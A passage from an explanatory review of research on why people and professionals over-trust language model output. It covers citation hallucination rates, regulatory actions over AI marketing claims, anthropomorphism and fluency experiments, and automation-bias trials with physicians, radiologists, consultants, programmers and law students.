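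Models have not improved steadily, however. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight successive default models of free ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found similarly uneven progress in academic references. The share of invented references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Even without marketing, a user who learned what to expect from one version might be wrong about the next.

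Models have more trouble recognising when no source supports the point. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took passages from court opinions, removed the holding of a cited case, and asked models to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 items the right choice was "none of these", but six generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of them. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so a good research product may do much better. But a tool that cites only real cases could still make this error constantly.

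### What regulators have done

Regulators have challenged some marketing claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. After an investigation, the attorney general concluded that the figure was likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it uses in future marketing.

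A doctor could hardly confirm from experience that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. To be 95% confident, the doctor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 41 years at 20 summaries every day. The claim would be easier to disprove, since a single severe error among the first 1,000 summaries would be strong evidence against it, but only if the doctor noticed the error.

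The doctor may also never have seen the figure. When a hospital buys the software and adds it to the records system, staff might reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. If so, marketing that persuades an institution can raise trust among its professionals even if they never read it. This is an inference, and the Texas settlement does not show that any doctor relied on a wrong summary because of the advertised rate.

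The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Commission, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop comparing the service to a human lawyer without evidence. Its customers were mainly consumers and small businesses, so the case shows that a company made an unsupported claim about lawyers' work, but not that the claim misled lawyers.

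Private lawsuits might provide better evidence of how marketing affects customers. The international law firm CMS points out in *LLM let you down?* that software contracts often limit a vendor's liability to a disappointed customer but cannot exclude liability for fraud. Because it would be difficult to prove that a vendor knowingly lied about a model, CMS expects customers to argue that the sales pitch implied something false, as investors in complex financial products have done with mixed success. The customer would have to show what it did because of the pitch, which cannot be learned from the published marketing.

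### Experiments that change what people are told

Researchers can test the effect of expectations by describing the same system differently to different people. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked lay people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They varied both the accuracy they stated for the model and the accuracy participants saw. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy people saw. This study is the clearest support for the proposed mechanism because it found changes in people's behaviour as well as their opinions. However, the participants' jobs did not depend on their predictions, and they had no independent source to check.

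*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several other experiments in which information about a system's accuracy increased reliance on it. Its own experiment varied messages about language models and found "nuanced effects" on reliance, so the older result may not carry over directly to chatbots. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research on reliance has used older kinds of AI, such as specialised classifiers, and that attempts to make reliance more appropriate have had mixed results.

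Descriptions without an accuracy figure can also change people's opinions of a chatbot. In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023), 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot after being told that it was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Those who were told it was caring rated it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The experiment measured how people perceived the chatbot, not whether they would have accepted false information from it.

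In *"AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same"* (Kloft and colleagues, 2024), volunteers had to tell letters apart on a screen. The researchers told them that an AI was adapting the display, either to improve their performance or to make it worse, but no AI was involved. Participants expected the AI to help even when they had been told it would do harm, and they did slightly better when they believed it was there. They seem to have started with high expectations that one negative description did not change. General publicity about AI may have produced those expectations, although people who volunteer for such studies may simply like technology. The study also did not test whether participants would accept wrong advice, because the task gave them none.

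Warnings have a clearer effect on trust. In the health information experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk lowered trust in language models by 0.45 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw a warning at roughly the 33rd percentile of those who did not. Warnings specific to health lowered trust further. People did not become more confident overall about when to rely on a model. Only those who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who knew less mostly just trusted the models less. Someone who trusts every answer less by the same amount may be no better at picking out the wrong ones.

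None of these experiments randomly assigned working professionals to different marketing claims and recorded whether they checked the output, and no published trial appears to have done so. Researchers do not always measure checking even when they give people false output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. It lists only reliance for a study that added disclaimers and other cues to a model's wrong answers on law school admission questions.

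A trial of whether hype makes professionals check less would not be hard to design. Researchers could show half of a group of lawyers LexisNexis's original page and the other half the edited one, give them all the same research tool with a few planted errors, and log which cited cases they opened. Until someone runs one, the claim rests on experiments with other people and on accounts from lawyers facing sanctions.

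### Reasons to doubt that hype matters much

Professionals are often suspicious of vendors. The lawyer who used Eve's program started out wary. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one legal AI product but did not develop "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure. So even buyers who distrust a vendor's figures can lack reliable ones of their own.

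People may also use a tool without believing the claims about it. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil*, a review of a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the demand for dubious AI deserves as much attention as the supply, and that broken institutions leave legal service providers and their clients desperate for a quick fix. On this view, an overworked lawyer might adopt a product she half distrusts because she can't get through her cases without it, and more honest advertising would change little.

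Overreliance does not require high expectations either, since the students in Skitka's study overrelied on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated. High expectations may still add to it, particularly when a false answer doesn't look wrong and the source that would contradict it is in another database.

Exaggerated warnings can mislead too. Charlotin writes in LLRX that people who cite the 2024 Stanford results against vendors in 2026 are "foolish", because the tools have improved so much. Under the same update rule, a lawyer who gives Westlaw's old 33% error rate the weight of 100 answers, and then finds no errors in 20 checks of a newer tool, still expects 33 / 120, or 27.5%, of its answers to be wrong. She might then go back to doing all her research without AI. In the Vals test, lawyers who worked that way scored nine points lower on accuracy than the AI products.

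## Does seeing a mind in a chatbot make people trust its answers?

A professional who has never seen a chatbot advertised may still expect too much of it, because its conversational replies make it seem to understand. Researchers have worried about this since the first chatbot.

### ELIZA and the habit of seeing minds

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, explained that the program searched each typed sentence for key words and applied the rules attached to them. One rule, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, turned "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" meant. When no rule fitted, ELIZA displayed a stock phrase such as "please go on". It resembled a psychotherapist who keeps the patient talking and adds very little.

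According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues told ELIZA about problems in their lives, and still felt a sense of intimacy with it after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes him as writing that he was startled by how "unequivocally they anthropomorphized it".

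ELIZA is weak evidence about whether people trust a chatbot's answers, because it didn't answer questions. Its users confided in it and grew attached to it, but it gave them no facts, such as dates or legal cases, that they could wrongly believe. The secretary's request to be left alone with it is also ambiguous, since anyone might want privacy from their boss while typing about their life.

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an influential account of when people anthropomorphise. They argued that people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge when something looks or behaves like a person. People do this more when they want to explain or predict something puzzling, or when they lack company. A chatbot can hold a conversation and is hard to predict, so the account implies that almost anyone might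 see a mind in it. Loneliness presumably matters less for a lawyer researching a motion than for someone talking to a companion app.

The way people talk about a chatbot is a poor guide to what they believe about it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number of users may mean it literally when they describe AI systems in mental terms. But people also call a car stubborn, and nobody thinks they are making a claim about its mind. Researchers therefore ask people to rate a system's mental capacities one by one.

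### Intelligence and feeling

People's ratings of a chatbot's mental capacities and states tend to fall into two groups. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) call these groups intelligence, which covers capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, and experience, which covers states such as fear, pleasure and hope. A person can easily attribute one to a chatbot but not the other.

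Believing that a chatbot is intelligent gives people an obvious reason to trust it. A person who understands a tax rule can apply it to an unusual case and will notice if the result makes no sense. A user who thinks a chatbot understands the rule will expect the same of it, and so expect few errors and hardly any absurd ones. But users can consider a chatbot intelligent without accepting its factual claims, since even a very intelligent colleague can be wrong about a deadline that changed last month.

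People might trust a chatbot more if they think it has feelings, because trust between people depends partly on goodwill. We have some reason to believe a friend who would hate to mislead us, and a sympathetic chatbot could seem like such a friend. But sympathy has little bearing on factual questions, such as which of two dates is correct. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may even see an emotional AI as volatile or biased.

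People also seem to base the two attributions on different cues. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which perceived consciousness depended more on a model's emotional expression and apparent reflection on its own thinking than on how much it appeared to know. A chatbot may therefore seem conscious without seeming well informed.

### Who takes the advice?

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether either attribution was correlated with willingness to follow advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers could control how accurate the advice was. In a separate task, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness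 and 20 other mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 100.

On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, meaning the capacity to feel. Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often. For participants who thought it had little capacity to feel, each extra 10 points for intelligence was associated with switching to its advice about 3 percentage points more often. Higher ratings for experience were associated with slightly less switching.

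People who thought ChatGPT more conscious didn't take its advice more. The data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one, although they didn't settle whether the true relationship was zero or slightly negative. Yet these people did say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). Measuring only stated trust would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human-likeness also affected stated trust more than behaviour.

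The advice was right only about 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers, so when the two disagreed, the advice was right about half the time. Participants switched to it in 58% of these cases and ended up no more accurate. The people who attributed the most intelligence to ChatGPT were therefore more willing to follow advice that was no better than their own judgement.

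This doesn't show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT caused anyone to follow its advice, because the researchers measured people's attributions without changing them. "Intelligence" here may also have little to do with anthropomorphism. A participant who rates ChatGPT highly for knowing and memory may simply mean that it usually gets things right, and we would expect such people to take its advice more often.

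### Adding a voice or an "I"

Experiments that make a system more human-like can provide better evidence about causes. The best-known evidence that human-like features increase trust comes from autonomous cars rather than chatbots. In a 2014 experiment, young adults anthropomorphised and trusted the car most when it had the name Iris, a gender and a recorded human voice.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tried something similar in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, using what looked like a language model. Each of their 2,165 American participants clicked a button to submit 20 ready-made questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received ready-made answers. One question was whether to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. Half the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. With or without the voice, the answers began with either "Here's what I found"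 or "Here's what the system found".

The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and led people to rate its answers as more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or, in general, whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Hearing an answer while reading it may also make it easier to follow, so people may have rated the answers as more accurate for reasons other than seeing a mind in the system.

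The word "I" had even less effect, and did not change ratings of human-likeness or overall trustworthiness. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites this experiment among its evidence that first-person pronouns make a language model's output more credible, a broader claim than the results support. Cohn and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped noticing the opening phrase after seeing it 20 times, so a more varied use of "I" could still matter.

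People who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. However, one of the five items in the human-likeness score was competence, so part of the correlation comes from the measure itself. The influence may also run the other way, with good answers making a system seem more human. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 written explanations of whether the system seemed like a real person. Participants who had found it human-like were more likely to mention the quality of its answers. One wrote that it "got to the point of the question".

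The 2026 paper reanalyses 1,485 of the original participants by generation, so it is not an independent replication. The voice had much the same effect at every age. Participants aged 18 to 26 and those aged 58 to 77 both gave the system's answers below-average ratings for accuracy, although the younger group gave it the lowest scores for human-likeness and the older group found it more human-like than average. Perceived human-likeness therefore cannot be the only influence on their trust.

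The reanalysis also found that people were less likely to say they would check an answer if they had rated it as accurate, and more likely to if they thought an error would be risky. Older participants were the most inclined to check answers about health and medication. But nobody in the experiment opened another source, and every answer was correct as far as the researchers knew. Rating a correct answer as accurate isn't misplaced trust, so the experiment can't show whether a voice makes people accept errors.

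### Warm chatbots and competent ones

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, type their own questions to Google's Gemini 2.0. Each participant had 18 exchanges with the chatbot on biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the rest, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (working out what somebody thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second exchange.

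| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

Competence raised trust a great deal without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human but did not significantly raise trust. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more human-like than those who discussed biology or history (4.09 against 3.32), but they did not trust it more.

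The effect of warmth is this experiment's best evidence that a human manner can raise trust. It was about a quarter the size of competence's effect, but even a small effect would be worrying, because friendliness is no reason to believe a claim about biology. The effect of competence may be reasonable, because the instructions changed the content of the replies as well as their tone, and a chatbot set to minimal competence may well have given worse answers. Most of the gain in trust from competence, 1.97 of the 2.31 points, came between the minimal and medium settings. As in Cohn's experiments, the outcome was a rating, and participants made no decision that depended on the answer.

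### Describing a product as if it had a mind

Vendors can encourage anthropomorphism before anyone uses a product by writing that it "knows" or "decides". In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether this raises trust. They invented 16 products, including two that gave legal recommendations, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described in each style, and asked which they would be more likely to trust.

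When participants thought of themselves as the user, they chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%, which is consistent with no preference. They split almost the same way when asked which product would give better output. Words such as "know" and "believe" seemed to help in the first round, where they described recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second round, Inie and colleagues used such words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the advantage disappeared. For the two legal products, people leaned towards the plain description of Judy and the human-like description of JurisDecide. The researchers conclude that the combination of product type and language matters more than human-like language alone.

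Some participants distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm. The products didn't exist, so participants had no output to accept or reject.

A later experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), measured people's views before and after they read anthropomorphic or non-anthropomorphic descriptions. For language models, it found weak evidence of a difference on one outcome and inconclusive results on the others. There may still be an effect too small for this experiment to detect. Descriptions can change what people think a model is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* found that presenting models as companions had this effect, but the effects on reliance were less clear.

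### Trusting good prose

A reader can also trust a well-written answer without having a view on whether a mind produced it. People believe railway timetables, and an encyclopedia entry can persuade them without their thinking about its author. Similarly, someone who takes clear prose and precise citations as signs of careful research may accept a hallucination that has both.

The effect of fluency on trust is hard to separate from anthropomorphism because fluent text may itself suggest a mind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users treated fluent output as evidence of understanding, even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. Fluent text might raise trust directly, or it might do so by convincing readers that the model understands the subject. If trust depends on that belief, teaching people that a model doesn't understand in the way they assume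 should reduce their trust in its answers. If fluency raises trust directly, the same teaching may change what people say about the model but have little effect on how much they rely on it.

How a developer can reduce overreliance depends on whether users are responding to a chatbot's human manner or to its good prose. Removing "I" and expressions of sympathy would help if the cause is the human manner, but if it is the prose, an impersonal memo with headings and footnotes could mislead users as much or more, because it looks like the documents professionals already rely on.

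A clean test would present the same false answer in clumsy and polished prose, each with and without human-like cues. It would measure how much people thought the model understood and how often they followed the wrong answer. Kadambi and colleagues come closest, because they raised trust without significantly raising human-likeness, but their competence setting improved the prose and the content at the same time.

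In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants saw almost no prose from the model, only a line such as "ChatGPT's choice: Germany", yet they switched answers in more than half of the disagreements. So people can rely on a model's advice even when it contains neither polished writing nor a human manner. However, participants may have remembered such writing, since many already used chatbots and all were told in the instructions that ChatGPT had gained attention for its "detailed and articulate responses".

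Readers may also respond less to differences between fluent answers than researchers expect. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), 99 people rated a model's responses similarly for competence, usefulness and trust, whichever of several prompts produced them, and most agreed that they trusted the assistant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### From lay people to professionals

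Most of these participants were lay people who read short answers and had nothing at stake. Expertise should weaken the effect of human-like cues, because a pharmacist, for example, can compare an answer about Topamax with what she already knows. Expertise helps less with details that experts normally look up, such as whether a particular case exists or what last month's guidance says. A lawyer reading a plausible citation may depend on appearances nearly as much as anyone else.

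Professionals also use the same tools for months and will see them fail. Research on older systems suggests two different reactions. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after it made mistakes, but *Humanizing Machines* cites studies in which human-like cues made people angrier and less satisfied when a system failed. Both could be true, since people can be angry with a colleague and still rely on them.

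In one experiment on professional work, Hurtado-da Silva (2025) tested language models with more and less human-like designs on 161 participants for the doctoral dissertation *LLM-Supported Knowledge Work*. The design affected how trustworthy participants found the model only by changing how human-like it seemed to them, which statisticians call full mediation. This is the clearest support for the anthropomorphism account in a work setting, and it fits poorly with Kadambi's finding that competence raises trust on its own.

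Full mediation is weaker evidence than it sounds because Hurtado-da Silva could assign people to a design but could not control whether they felt the model was human-like. Participants who already liked the model may have rated it highly on both human-likeness and trustworthiness, which would produce some of the same pattern. Full mediation also doesn't show how large the effect was. The outcome was perceived trustworthiness, which in Colombatto's study rose with attributions of consciousness even though advice-taking did not.

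Anthropomorphism is hard to prove outside the laboratory, even when it is easy to suspect. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how news outlets reported in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating sexualised images of girls. Grok had produced the apology because a user prompted it for a "heartfelt apology". Reuters first treated it as a statement, and other outlets adapted the story. Some headlines described Grok as apologising, but the journalists seem mainly to have mistaken the post for an official company statement, which they could have done without believing that Grok felt sorry.

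Ball's other example involves lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage, who are suing Google over the books it used to train its Gemini models. Their complaint says that Gemini "confirmed" that a certain novel was in its training data. A model doesn't normally have access to a record of its training, so its output on the point is weak evidence, unlike an author's admission of having read a book. The lawyers may have known this. One of their firms replied that the case rested on passages Gemini had reproduced word for word, and that it looked forward to hearing Google argue that the rest was not significant. We can't tell from the exchange with Gemini what the lawyers believed about it, just as we can't tell what the lawyer in the Mata case believed about ChatGPT when he asked it whether his citations were real.

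Jim Everett, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies trust in AI, told Ball that people do attribute intentions to chatbots. But he also gave a more ordinary reason why people who know the risks become careless: the systems are "good enough for quite a few tasks". A professional who has accepted 50 sound answers might accept the next one without checking it, whether or not she sees a mind behind it.

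## Do trained professionals follow wrong advice from a model?

Experiments can show how a model's advice changes professionals' work, because researchers decide who receives which advice and know which of it is wrong. A court record doesn't allow that comparison, since it doesn't show what a lawyer would have written without the chatbot. Most of the experiments on professionals come from medicine, where researchers can write up a patient with a known diagnosis and score participants' answers against it.

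### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants were qualified physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

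Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. Half the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

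| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The figures for the leading diagnosis are scores rather than proportions of correct answers. Under the registered plan, which MedPath reproduces, the most accurate diagnosis earns full marks and a reasonable alternative earns half marks.

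These averages understate how much scores fell when the advice was wrong, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those physicians matched the other group's 90.5% on the three cases with sound advice, they must have scored about 62% on the three with wrong advice to average 76.1%. That would be a drop of nearly 29 points, even though some of them never consulted ChatGPT.

The drop is harder to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. A physician who has no idea what is wrong with a patient and follows ChatGPT will be right only when it is, but she never gives up a correct judgement of her own. An earlier Pakistani trial suggests that this matters. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, AI-trained physicians who used only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials had different participants, so their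 scores aren't directly comparable, but physicians in Qazi's trial may have done better with flawed advice than they would have done with none. The errors clearly lowered their scores compared with perfect advice, which no real model provides.

Every participant had the 20 hours of training, so the trial also can't show what the training achieved, only that it was not enough to prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested adding nudges to the training, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

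The sample of forty-four people is small, though even the smallest loss in the interval is eight points. The planted errors may be a bigger limitation. Mistakes that a researcher considers plausible may be easier or harder to spot than those a model actually makes, and a doctor who found that half of a tool's recommendations were wrong would presumably stop using it. The patients were also invented, so they couldn't return the next day with new symptoms, which is how doctors discover some of their errors.

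### Wrong advice before language models

Doctors followed wrong advice from computers long before ChatGPT. Research reviewed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012 and by Lyell and Coiera in 2017 produced two often-quoted figures. Clinicians overturned their own correct decisions after wrong advice in 6 to 11% of cases, and wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The second figure is relative, so clinicians who got 20% of cases wrong unaided would get about 25% wrong with bad advice. Both figures measure something different from the Lahore result, which looks much larger. Rosbach and colleagues also counted overturned correct decisions in their study of pathologists, some of whom worked under time pressure.

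*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of real patients whose automated electrocardiogram readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45.5%.

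The researchers deliberately built up the radiologists' confidence, so these figures may be unusually high. But ordinary use could have a similar effect, since a tool that is right most of the time will often give ten correct answers in a row.

It's also uncertain how much of this is due to automation. In an experiment described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians received accurate or inaccurate advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from an AI or a human. They were susceptible to the wrong advice under both labels. Perhaps people find it hard to ignore a specific suggestion. In practice, however, according to the article, doctors often ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves and then discuss it, whereas an automated suggestion may be there from the start.

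### How radiologists handled GPT-4's own mistakes

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's unedited output rather than planting errors in it. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without the model. The others saw a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

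| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' agreement when GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' agreement when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. At least outside the list group, the radiologists agreed with GPT-4's right diagnoses about three times as often as with its wrong ones. Still, when GPT-4 was wrong, they ended up with its diagnosis in more than a quarter of cases.

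Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them catch errors. The table gives limited support for this, because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time both with the reasoning and with most of the plain answers. GPT-4's advice was also more accurate in the reasoning format. The format's advantage was no longer significant in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, although it remained in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier trial of a deliberately biased image classifier, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy (61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations).

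The ranked list seems to have been the most misleading format, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others. However, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the reasoning format, so the two groups did not face the same errors.

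The radiologists gave no answer before seeing the advice, so their agreement with it does not show that it influenced them. A small Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), shows how much agreement and influence can differ. In it, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and generated suggestions, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations.

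When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it. It matched 38.8% of the time when they couldn't, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctors and the software. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out that it made no difference. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

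### When patients' results contradict the AI

Doctors might follow wrong advice at first and then correct themselves when they see the results. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians the chance to do this. The "AI" was fictitious, not a language model, and it only labeled imaginary patients as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug.

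Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label, and decided whether to give each one the drug. The screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

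| | Label | Share given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive". Treating all 30 would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

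The physicians had the information they needed, but following the labels made it harder to use. In the first experiment, the average physician left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave very little evidence of how many would have recovered without the drug. To test the label properly, a physician would have had to withhold the drug from more patients who were supposed to benefit most, and few doctors would feel comfortable doing that in a clinic.

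The labels explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but the AI should not be blamed for the belief that the useless drug worked. People often overrate a treatment when most patients would recover without it, and the experiment had no group without labels for comparison.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this one was reliable, to follow its labels more closely. They found no such relationship in the first experiment and did not test for it in the second. Stated trust in the system didn't predict how closely Skitka's students followed it either. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested. They may reasonably have assumed it had, because doctors usually work with validated classifications and learn not to override them without a good reason. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession, and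 in practice doctors would also have the patient's history and test results.

### Consultants, programmers and law students

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) is the best-known experiment outside medicine. It tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and had the comparison group that the Lahore trial lacked. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with the model worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also wrote a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, in which the spreadsheet numbers were misleading unless consultants read them together with interview notes.

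About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the problem, compared with 60 to 70% of those with GPT-4. Because all the consultants worked on the same problem and were randomly assigned to work with or without the model, GPT-4 must have led some of them away from an answer they would otherwise have reached. Consultants who also received a short introduction to using GPT-4 did no better than those who received only the model. A current model might well solve the problem, so the percentages are dated, but the experiment is still unusually clear evidence that professionals can rely too much on a model.

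Programmers in a 2025 trial overestimated the usefulness of AI tools but did not simply accept the tools' suggestions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly allowed or barred AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers had in their own projects. The tools, which date from early 2025, made the developers 19% slower, yet the developers afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, so they reviewed the code critically.

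In the trial closest to legal practice, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students realistic assignments to complete with a general reasoning model, a legal research tool or no AI. Both kinds of AI improved the students' work on most of the assignments. Compared with using no AI, the general model also led to more invented material, while the research tool led to about the same amount. Practising lawyers might have caught more of the invented material, though the court cases give some reason to doubt that.

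### Rejecting good advice

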